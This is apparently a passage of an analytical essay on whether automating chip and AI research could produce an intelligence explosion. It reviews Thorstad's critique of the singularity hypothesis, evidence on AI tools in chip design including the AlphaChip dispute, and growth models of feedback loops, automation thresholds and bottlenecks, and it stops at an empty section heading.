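In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) used the 18-fold figure to argue against an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that bottlenecks and physical limits tend to stop rapid growth. He also argued that research would still get harder after machines took it over, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Even a small rate of diminishing returns would have a very large effect when compounded over many rounds of improvement.

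The difficulty of chip research compounds, but so does the researchers' speed. At a β of 0.2, the research needed for a doubling rises 4-fold over ten doublings, while the speed of emulated researchers rises about 1,000-fold. Over twenty doublings, the research needed rises 16-fold and the speed about a million-fold. Thorstad shows that difficulty will rise, but for his argument to hold for chips, he would need to show that it rises at least as fast as the hardware improves.

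Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom is better founded. Bostrom (2014) assumed that Moore's Law had taken a roughly constant design effort, and concluded that the effort needed for each unit of improvement falls in inverse proportion to a system's capability. Thorstad points out that effort had grown 18-fold. Correcting Bostrom's assumption makes less difference than this suggests, at least for hardware. With a β of 0.2, the effort per unit falls as A^(−0.8) instead of A^(−1). When the system does its own research, growth then follows A^1.8 instead of A², which still gives a finite-time singularity. Thorstad says that the evidence points to increasing difficulty, but this is true only of each percentage gain, and Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit.

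Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, made a similar argument in 2018 using computer chess, where ratings rose linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. It suggested that intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly if designing machines were like chess.

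A straight line in chess ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. The comparison also fits chip design badly. In the formula behind the Princeton forecast, designers of constant intelligence improve machines by a constant amount each year, whereas human engineers, with a modestly growing staff, improved chips by a constant percentage.

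The slow growth of intelligence doesn't affect the case of emulated researchers, because the thought experiment holds their intelligence fixed. Thorstad's argument counts against Chalmers's combined case, in which each generation of machines is also 10% more intelligent than the last. Thorstad notes that Chalmers supports it with a single comparison, between Turing and an average person, from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The estimate of β for chips rests on a much longer record, covering about 21 doublings.

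A long-running trend can still end. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to world population growth, which implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the UN projections he cites show it levelling off at about 11 billion. The 43 years of chip data come from one technology, and β could be much higher near the limits of silicon or during a search for its replacement.

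Suppose β is 0.2 for the first five doublings after the parity date and then jumps to 3.1, the figure for the whole economy. The first doubling takes 18 months, and the emulated researchers complete all five in about 3.3 years. The sixth takes 8 months, the seventh three years and the eighth almost 13 years. After seven doublings, chips would be 128 times as fast, and this would have taken seven years instead of the ten and a half needed at the old pace of 18 months per doubling.

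## What AI now does in chip design and manufacturing

The runaway calculations assume that software can do a chip researcher's whole job. As of late 2026, AI systems do some chip design tasks. A few experimental agents (programs in which a language model plans steps, runs tools and reacts to the results) have produced finished layouts for small processors from written descriptions. Most published results come from the organisations that built the systems. These organisations usually report how long a task took, which is a poor guide to how soon a chip goes on sale.

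### Architecture and circuit code

Architects decide what a chip should do and how its parts should share the work. AI helps them mainly with narrow choices that a computer can score. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, other software runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The company's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better rules for choosing which data to discard from a cache, a small and fast memory. This took two days, where people had previously needed months. The company doesn't specify whether the rules went into a chip or into software.

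Other researchers are testing language models on larger architectural choices. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for designing hardware and software together with AI agents, cites work that uses a language model to look for bottlenecks in a graphics chip and guide changes to its architecture. People still decide what the chip is for, where the search starts and what counts as a good score.

Engineers then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its AI system rewrote the Verilog for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. Google checked that the circuit still worked and put the change into an upcoming TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), its in-house AI chip. Google acknowledged that its ordinary design software had independently found the same saving at a later step.

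By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, said that a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" had gone into the silicon, though he may have meant the same change. Google Cloud claims that AlphaEvolve "accelerated the design" of the next TPUs by finding more efficient circuits, but gives no figure for the time saved. More efficient circuits improve a chip but don't necessarily make it available sooner.

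The figures for code that runs on chips are more precise. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made that code 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the code accounted for only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could save. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a common routine in language models, by up to 32.5%. Google says that tuning such code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Running times are easy to measure, so the speed figures are probably reliable even though Google produced them.

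Agents can also write complete circuit descriptions. Earlier systems mostly handled isolated components or simplified instructions, but in *Spec2RTL-Agent* (2025), agents generated circuit code from three real specification documents with limited human help. *ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) splits the work between agents that write the code, test it, produce the layout and fit the result into a larger chip. *EvolVE* (2026) applies evolutionary search, the general approach behind AlphaEvolve, to Verilog.

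The most complete example is a processor that an AI agent designed in 12 hours. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how their company, Verkor, gave the agent manuals, standard design tools and a 219-word list of requirements. The processor had to follow RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute. The agent wrote and reviewed a proposal, then wrote and tested the circuit code one module at a time. It ran the layout software and revised the code wherever signals arrived too late. The software calculated that the finished design could run at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz that Verkor had asked for. Krishna and colleagues compare its benchmark score to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron, a low-end processor.

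They also note that a leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months to bring to market. Comparing that with the agent's 12 hours would be very misleading. The agent designed a processor core about 70 micrometres across, without its caches. Verkor had already specified much of the architecture, including a simple five-stage pipeline that starts no more than one instruction per clock cycle. University students build processors like this as coursework, so the language models' training data probably contained many examples. The layout also followed the rules of an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, so no factory could have manufactured it as it stood.

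Agents are moving on to larger designs. *CHIA* also cites a follow-up from Verkor in which an agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. Researchers have started testing agents' designs on real hardware. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) uses FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Agents get feedback from a physical chip without waiting months for a factory to make one, although an FPGA runs a design much more slowly than a purpose-built chip would.

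### Verification

Krishna and colleagues say that verification, the search for design mistakes before manufacturing, often accounts for more than half of a chip project's spending. One tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and mistakes are hard to repair once they are in the silicon.

Design Conductor checked its processor by running the same test programs on it and on Spike, an existing simulator of RISC-V processors, and investigating any difference. In one case, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still executed an instruction it should have skipped, which put a value in the wrong register (one of the processor's small storage slots). The agent traced this to the circuit that should have cancelled that instruction, and proposed a fix. Engineers spend a lot of time on this kind of work, so automating it is significant.

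However, the agent could check its work against a trusted simulator. For a new chip design, engineers have to write that reference themselves, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding what the chip should do in unusual situations. Companies also want much stronger evidence than a set of passed test programs before they pay for manufacturing. And an agent that writes tests instantly still has to wait for the simulations, which are slow and use a lot of computing power.

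Mohammed (2025) kept engineers more closely involved. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, engineers guided an agent that designed and tested simple processors, especially in debugging and converting the code into logic gates. Neither Mohammed nor Verkor verified a commercial chip, so their work doesn't show how much time agents would save on one.

### Physical layout and the AlphaChip dispute

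An early step in layout is deciding where to put a chip's largest components, called macros, many of which are blocks of memory. Software then fits the much smaller logic cells around them. Good macro positions keep the wires short and leave enough room to run them.

Google's AlphaChip treats placement as a game. It places one macro at a time on a grid. Once all the macros are placed, other software positions groups of smaller cells and scores the result, combining estimates of wire length, component crowding and wire congestion. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, a neural network adjusts so that placements with good scores become more likely. Google pre-trains the network on blocks from earlier chips so that it is already partly trained when it starts on a new block.

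Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced the method and claimed it could match or beat human placements in under six hours, when people needed several weeks. *Nature* published the full paper in 2021. Google then used the method in more of its chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 blocks placed by the method in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, as well as seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. According to Google's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the method used 3.2% less wire than human experts in the v5e and 6.2% less in Trillium.

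Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran the main independent tests, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In their first round, Google's published code did worse than commercial software and worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it. In *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov reviewed these results and an unpublished internal Google study. He concluded that Google's method was slower than the alternatives and produced worse layouts, and he pointed out that Google's six-hour figure excluded pre-training.

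Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped pre-training, which had cut the time to reach a similar result on one test block from 48 hours to 6. They also said it had used about a twentieth as many processes to gather training data and half as many graphics chips, stopped training too early, and tested on older manufacturing technologies.

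Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with these objections in mind. They used the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, allowed up to twice the recommended training, gathered training data with about ten times as many processes as before, and added 7-nanometre designs. They compared the methods on three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing needed less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on a measure of signal timing in more than half of them. A commercial tool from Cadence used the least wire in eight of the nine.

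The difference in speed was much larger. For one design, the Cadence tool took 20 minutes on eight processors, while AlphaChip took 64 hours on eight graphics chips and hundreds of processor threads. Cheng's machines trained the network about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's published rate, and this run used twice the recommended training. With the recommended training, Google's own set-up might have needed about 12 hours, still about 37 times as long as the Cadence tool.

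Google's best evidence is a comparison from May 2020, which it has described but not published in full. Engineers ranked placements for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best placement more often than human experts did. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Google keeps the blocks secret, and the commercial tools' licences forbid Google to publish comparisons with them. Communications of the ACM reported that it asked Google for benchmarks of AlphaChip and did not get them.

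Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip. Kahng helped develop one of the older methods in the comparison, and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov also co-wrote the unpublished Google study and did not disclose this in his review.

Google fired an employee who had challenged the research, and he sued, alleging fraud. Goldie and colleagues say he had told a Google investigator that he had no evidence of fraud. *Nature* reviewed the paper again and published an addendum in 2024. Google's researchers regard the addendum as a vindication, while Markov thinks it leaves his main objections unanswered.

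Both sets of results could be right. A network trained on earlier TPU blocks may do well on similar blocks in the next TPU but badly on other companies' designs. Cheng and colleagues got better scores from AlphaChip than Google had posted for its one published 7-nanometre test block, so they were probably running it correctly. Simulated annealing still produced a layout with 14% less wire than AlphaChip's. The public evidence therefore doesn't support a claim that AlphaChip is better in general, although Google had good reason to care about the quality of its own chips when it chose to use AlphaChip.

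Who is right matters less for the pace of hardware progress, because this step could already be quick without AlphaChip. The Cadence tool placed the macros in under two hours in every test. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* contrasts the hours AlphaChip takes with "weeks or months of human effort", but the human experts in Cheng's tests took less than 12 hours per design. Google's figure probably covers more than choosing positions. Markov complained that Google had never broken it down, so it might include time spent waiting or changing the design for other reasons.

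Research on automating layout continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests learning the reward function from experts' layouts, since wire length and congestion miss much of what makes a placement good. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tests language-model agents on a broader range of physical design tasks. Engineers still set the constraints, judge whether the result is good enough to manufacture, and redo parts of the layout when the circuit code changes late in the project.

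### Masks, processes and factories

Graphics chips had already made mask calculations many times faster, and AI can now also improve the code that does them. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a chip-manufacturing start-up, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster. Substrate used the extra speed to run much larger simulations, just as Intel had often used better computers to do more calculation in about the same time. Engineers still have to check the simulations against patterns printed on real wafers.

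In process development, AI could save more time by reducing the number of experiments. Lam Research, which makes machines for etching chips, tested this in 2023 with a simulated etching process. Each experiment had a notional price, and engineers and algorithms chose machine settings to reach a target at the lowest total cost. The engineers made faster progress at first, when there was little data, but the algorithms did the final fine-tuning at much lower cost. When experts started the work and an algorithm finished it, the total cost was half what it was when experts did it all.

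Running fewer experiments would reduce the wait for physical results, which limits how much fast thinking can speed up research. But Lam measured cost rather than time, and it simulated a single step, whereas the steps of a real process affect one another. Engineers also had to choose the machine, the materials and the target before the algorithm could start. A 50% saving on one kind of tuning would shorten the development of a whole process by much less than 50%.

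Chip factories were highly automated long before language models. Software sends wafers to machines, adjusts settings using measurements from earlier wafers, and sorts images of defects. Engineers investigate unfamiliar faults and decide when to change the process. Better control can raise the share of working chips and help a new factory reach full production sooner, but each wafer must still go through every step. None of the work cited here measures how much AI has shortened the time it takes to develop a process or the months a wafer spends in the factory.

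### Whether chips arrive sooner

When companies say AI saves time, they are often describing how much each engineer gets done. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had used its AI layout software on 100 commercial designs and that some had more than tripled their productivity. A company might use such a gain to finish sooner, but it could also employ fewer engineers or try more versions of the design. Google DeepMind reports that the chip designer MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up the development of its most advanced chips, but gives no dates or figure for the time saved.

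As a rough example, suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another 5 to produce and test the first samples. If writing the circuit code and laying it out take 8 of the 24 months, and AI halves that time, the total falls from 29 months to 25, or by 14%. If AI also halves another 8 months of verification, the total falls to 21 months.

No published evidence shows savings that large on a commercial chip. AI has clearly shortened some individual tasks, such as tuning code. But block placement was already fast, and demonstrations of agents have so far used much simpler designs, so I'd guess that AI has saved weeks rather than months on a new chip that uses an existing process. There is too little evidence to estimate, even roughly, how much time it has saved on developing a new manufacturing process.

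Google's release dates don't show the effect of AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, the layouts for the TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium reached tape-out in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Google announced the chips publicly in August 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, so the wait after tape-out fell from 36 months to 27 and then 19. AlphaChip's work on a layout is finished by tape-out, so faster placement can't explain the shorter waits. Google may also have used the chips internally before announcing them.

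Nvidia now releases new AI chips for data centres every year instead of about every two years, but this is weak evidence that AI has sped up chip development. Its new architectures still came out in 2020, 2022 and 2024, with the next planned for 2026, and the releases in between are improved versions of existing ones. Nvidia's revenue also grew enormously over this period, which allowed it to hire more engineers and develop more products at once. In manufacturing, the time between TSMC's major new processes has grown since 2020.

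None of the sources cited here measures how much AI has shortened the time between chip generations, and these schedules show no speed-up attributable to it. It may be too early for agents to have had an effect. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to go from design to market, so one started in March 2026, when they published their report, would reach the market between September 2027 and March 2029.

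## How software, chips and chip factories feed one another

New chips take years to arrive, but software for existing chips can improve much sooner. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that an automated researcher needs, a data centre can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The calculations so far cover only the loop between researchers and chips. They leave out the improvements that automated researchers would make to their own software at the same time, and the extra chips that would come from companies building more factories.

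*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three separate feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other programs behind AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the mental work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, so that the same factories make better chips. This loop includes chip design and the thinking part of process development. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them to produce more chips.

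They expect companies to automate the loops in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect training data from their own employees' work. Chip research involves more varied tasks, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI models. Its experiments are physical, so an AI system would also wait longer to learn whether it had done a task well. Factories come last because automating them requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

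The delays lengthen from software to chips to chip factories. Training a new leading AI model takes about three months. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but speeding up a large population of automated researchers requires roughly as many new chips as already exist. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that making that many takes about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about that often. That estimate may be too long, because *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Building new factories takes years.

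### The odds that each loop accelerates

A loop accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1, meaning that doubling the research input more than doubles the output. The table gives Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimates. Its last column shows how far each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

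| Loop | Main delay | r | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | about 50% | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | many months | about 5, before adjustments | about 65% | a million-fold |
| Chip production | years | 1 or more | about 80% | 100,000-fold |

The figure of 5 for chips comes from the historical record, and two adjustments reduce it. The historical input included laboratories and test wafers as well as thinking, and AI would supply only the thinking. Chips are also closer to their physical limits than they were in the past. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill still think r will probably stay above 1.

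An estimate of r that starts at 5 could end with odds of only 65% after two adjustments. If doubling the thinking alone has half the effect of doubling everything, r falls to 2.5. If the approaching limits halve it again, r is 1.25, barely above the threshold. The halvings are only illustrations, and nobody has measured either adjustment well.

The odds that the combined loops accelerate are about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. If the uncertainties about software and chips were independent, the chance that at least one of them accelerates would be over 82%. The 75% therefore implies that whatever might weaken one loop would probably weaken the other too. All these percentages are judgements from a rough research note and ignore human obstacles such as regulation and war.

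### Robots that build chip factories

The argument for the production loop is the simplest. If robots can build everything that goes into a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and r is 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

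This only works if the robots can build the whole supply chain. An EUV machine contains parts made by other specialised machines, which in turn need more specialised machines to make them. If one link still depends on a few hundred skilled people, doubling the number of robots doesn't double the number of EUV machines.

A high r also doesn't make the loop fast. If robots could copy the entire chip industry in three years, about as long as it takes to build and equip one factory today, the number of chips would double every three years. The computing power of AI chips sold per quarter already doubles every nine months, mostly because buyers spend more. Robots would therefore have to cut construction times greatly just to match present growth, though that growth depends on spending that can't rise this quickly forever.

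Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think the eventual limit on the speed of progress could be very high. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain, so copying computing hardware that fast is physically possible. They concede that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and that a general-purpose chip might take longer to make. If effective compute could double every day, AI would progress about 100 times as fast as it has recently. They present this as a theoretical possibility, not a forecast.

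### From one sector to the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues use a 2026 growth model to study how much one loop helps another, which the separate odds don't show. Their model extends the condition for accelerating growth to several linked sectors. They ask how much of the work AI has to do before growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating until the equations reach infinity.

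It helps to start with hardware research alone. Suppose AI performs a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest. The model assumes that 1% more AI labour always raises the total research input by f per cent. In the long run, 1% more research input makes chips r per cent better. Chips that are 1% better also supply 1% more AI labour for the same money. A 1% improvement therefore comes back as a further improvement of rf per cent, and growth is explosive if

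rf > 1

For hardware, r is 5, so automating 20% of hardware research is enough.

The amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency, the performance of each chip and the number of chips, all multiplied together. When AI also does some of the software research, 1% more AI labour leads to improvements in both software and chips. Both add to the supply of AI labour, so the condition becomes

r_S f_S + r_H f_H > 1

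where S stands for software and H for hardware. Neither loop has to reach 1 without the other. With r at about 1 for software, automating half of software research and a tenth of hardware research is just enough, and so is automating 17% of each.

Hardware research counts five times as much as software research in this sum because its r is five times as high. Both technologies have improved quickly, but research input for chips grew only a fifth as fast as chips improved. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and an r of about 1 implies that research input for software grew nearly as fast as software improved. Automating the same share of tasks therefore brings far more doublings in chips than in software.

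The last step adds investment. If AI also helps to produce ordinary goods and services, the economy has more to spend, and its owners can use some of the extra output to buy more chips. AI can also do some of the research that raises productivity in general. The condition then has four terms:

r_S f_S + r_H f_H + (r_G / s) f_G + f_Y > 1

Here G is general research, Y is the production of goods and services, and s is the share of income that goes to workers, about 60%. Dividing by s accounts for the extra buildings and machines that a more productive economy can afford. General research has an r of about 0.3, so its weight is about 0.5. The four weights are then 1, 5, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 7.5, and 1 divided by 7.5 is about 13%. This is a simplified form of the model, but it reproduces the three thresholds.

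| What AI automates | Software research | Hardware research | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of hardware research | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 17% of software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13% of tasks everywhere | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| all software research and 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1.33 |

In their column, Davidson and colleagues say that automating hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating the production of final goods. The figure in their working paper is five times, which agrees with the weights here.

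The effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the original improvement. If each leads to another nine-tenths its size, the total is 10 times the original. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points would make growth explosive.

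### The six-year simulation

The last row of the table corresponds to a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and automated 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years.

The simplified condition shows why so little automation elsewhere can matter. Software research contributes about 1.0, which is almost exactly the threshold on its own. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware. If AI had already taken over software research, slow progress in automating chip research might therefore be enough to cross the threshold.

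But the result also depends heavily on r for software. At 0.4, the bottom of the range in the earlier research note, the total is 0.73 and growth isn't explosive. Companies would then have to automate about 9% of the tasks elsewhere, instead of 5%, to reach the threshold. At 1.2, software would pass the threshold by itself. The simulation also leaves out the time needed to make chips, and any minimum generation time would prevent a literal singularity.

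### When people still have to do some of the tasks

The most doubtful assumption is that 1% more AI labour adds the same percentage to research however much AI labour there already is. This implies that a company could make up for a shortage of people by having AI do an enormous amount of the automated work. A chip company, for example, could make up for a lack of engineers in the factory by running a billion more simulations.

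The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The thresholds above assume a σ of 1. When σ is below 1, the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks. If AI supplies as much labour as the human researchers, the team does twice as much research as the people would alone. If AI supplies 9 times as much labour as the researchers, the team does 3.6 times as much research, and at 99 times it does 3.96 times as much. No amount of AI labour can raise this to 4 times.

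At the start of that example, 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to research. By the end it adds only 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and accept that it is an important part of the economics of AI. Because of it, the 13% and 20% thresholds are much too low if automation stops there.

A formula from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the most research a fixed human staff could do with unlimited AI help. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, the maximum is

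1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the staff could do alone. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for AI research, and nobody cited here has estimated it for chip research. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which research needs every task in fixed proportions.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum research, σ = 0.61 | Maximum research, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 times | 1.25 times |
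| 50% | 5.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times | 100 times |

With bottlenecks, automating 20% of hardware research and then stopping would less than double research effort. But this limit rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks, because people can concentrate on the ones that remain. That is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

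Tadepalli works out how fast that is for AI software, with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. Each round of progress must reduce the computing power needed for AI labour by enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, and must also shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Doing very well at one can't compensate for failing at the other, because running more copies of an AI is useless if they can't do the tasks that are holding up the work, and an AI that can do every task achieves little if there is only enough computing power to run a few copies.

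He expresses both as returns that have to exceed 1. His central estimates for recent progress are 1.07 for efficiency, which is only just enough, and 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do. But these estimates are very uncertain, and growth became explosive in only 49% of his simulations.

His condition sets a surprisingly low requirement for chips. With a β of 0.2 and a σ of 0.61, each doubling of chip performance has to shrink the human-only share of tasks by about 5%. If AI could do half the tasks today, it would need to do about 53% after one doubling and 71% after ten. With a β of about 1, as in software, each doubling would have to shrink the human-only share by about 24%. Automation can be slower in chip research because the difficulty of that research rises so slowly.

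This calculation has an important gap because it counts the months a test wafer spends in the factory as a task that AI could take over. The requirement therefore applies only to the thinking part of the work, and it is the minimum for any acceleration in growth, however slight.

### When software research needs more chips

Bottlenecks can also make one loop depend on another. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If the important tests require training models about as large as the biggest current ones, a thousand times as many automated researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

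*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the version of its model that allows for the growing size of experiments, σ is about 0, which means extra researchers would achieve little without a proportional increase in computing power. The paper finds that this estimate is very sensitive to how research works, and its sample of four companies over ten years is small.

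If that version is right, the software loop can't run far ahead of the chip loops, and much of the initial push in the six-year simulation disappears. Better chips would become more valuable because they would allow larger experiments as well as more researchers. But the pace would depend on how quickly companies could design, make and install chips, and those steps have the longer delays.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also describe the reverse case, in which software progress speeds up chip progress. Software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI systems invent much faster ways to develop and make chips. The chip loops then start out fast instead of speeding up gradually. This depends on software being able to improve a lot while running on existing chips, and on much of the physical delay coming from problems that better thinking can solve.

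### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones makes the strongest case that bottlenecks will slow progress. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls the tasks that hold up the rest "weak links" and argues that growth will accelerate only after companies have automated the vast majority of them.

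In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate from US economic history that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Most of the benefit, however, came from giving machines new tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Weak links limit the gains from improving a fixed set of machines, just as they limit the gains from adding AI labour to a fixed set of tasks.

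The evidence for this is less solid than the precise percentage makes it look. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and they themselves call the measurement "heroic".

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. In both cases, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for decades, but it explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

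These numbers are preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes an earlier draft in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation sooner, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

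Despite their different forecasts, Davidson and colleagues accept that weak links matter, and Jones and Tonetti accept that full automation could make growth explode. They differ mainly over how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from a growth model. Benjamin Jones (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how well AI performs its tasks also matters, which the simple thresholds leave out.

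Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are also for the whole economy, and chips have improved about a million-fold while the economy grew by a few per cent a year. Weak links in chip research and manufacturing would directly delay a better chip, but those in hospitals or schools would do little to delay it, except by limiting the money available for factories.

### Thresholds without dates

Knowing that a threshold has been passed is very little help in predicting when anything would happen. The table below shows this for hardware research alone, with a β of 0.2, a σ of 1, a fixed human staff, and a fixed number of chips for the AI to run on. In every row, the first doubling takes 18 months and physical work has no minimum time.

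| Share of hardware research AI does | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 years | never |
| 20% | 15 years | never |
| 25% | 13 years | 44 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 8 years |
| 100% | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |

At exactly 20%, chips keep doubling every 18 months without any new staff. At 25%, growth is explosive, but the first ten doublings together take only two years less, so the difference would be hard to notice for a long time. Davidson and colleagues also warn that growth just above the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity. In practice, moving from 25% to 50% matters far more than moving from 19% to 21%.

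The thresholds also depend on a single estimate of how quickly chip research gets harder, the β of 0.2 from Bloom and colleagues' study of Moore's Law. For hardware alone, the share AI has to automate equals β. The next table shows the same calculation with only β changed, using other values from the same study and from the slow growth of clock speeds.

| Basis for β | β | Hardware research only | Software and hardware research | Tasks everywhere |
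|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest count of chip research | 0.14 | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Main estimate | 0.2 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Intel and AMD only | 0.39 | 39% | 28% | 20% |
| Clock speed since 2004 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 29% |
| Whole US economy | 3.1 | never | 76% | 35% |

The last row could apply if silicon chips reached their limits and finding a replacement proved as hard as ordinary research. Hardware would then count for less than a third as much as software, instead of five times as much. In the six-year simulation, the total would fall from 1.33 to about 1.09, which is still above the threshold. But nearly all of it would come from software, whose own r could easily be below 1.

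## What automating AI research has done to its pace so far

AI companies are automating their own research faster than any other field is, so they offer the closest real test of the thought experiment. Automation speeds up AI progress only if it helps research teams get more done and the extra research makes AI systems improve faster. But a company can automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments, or run many more experiments and find only small improvements.

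### From tasks to research output

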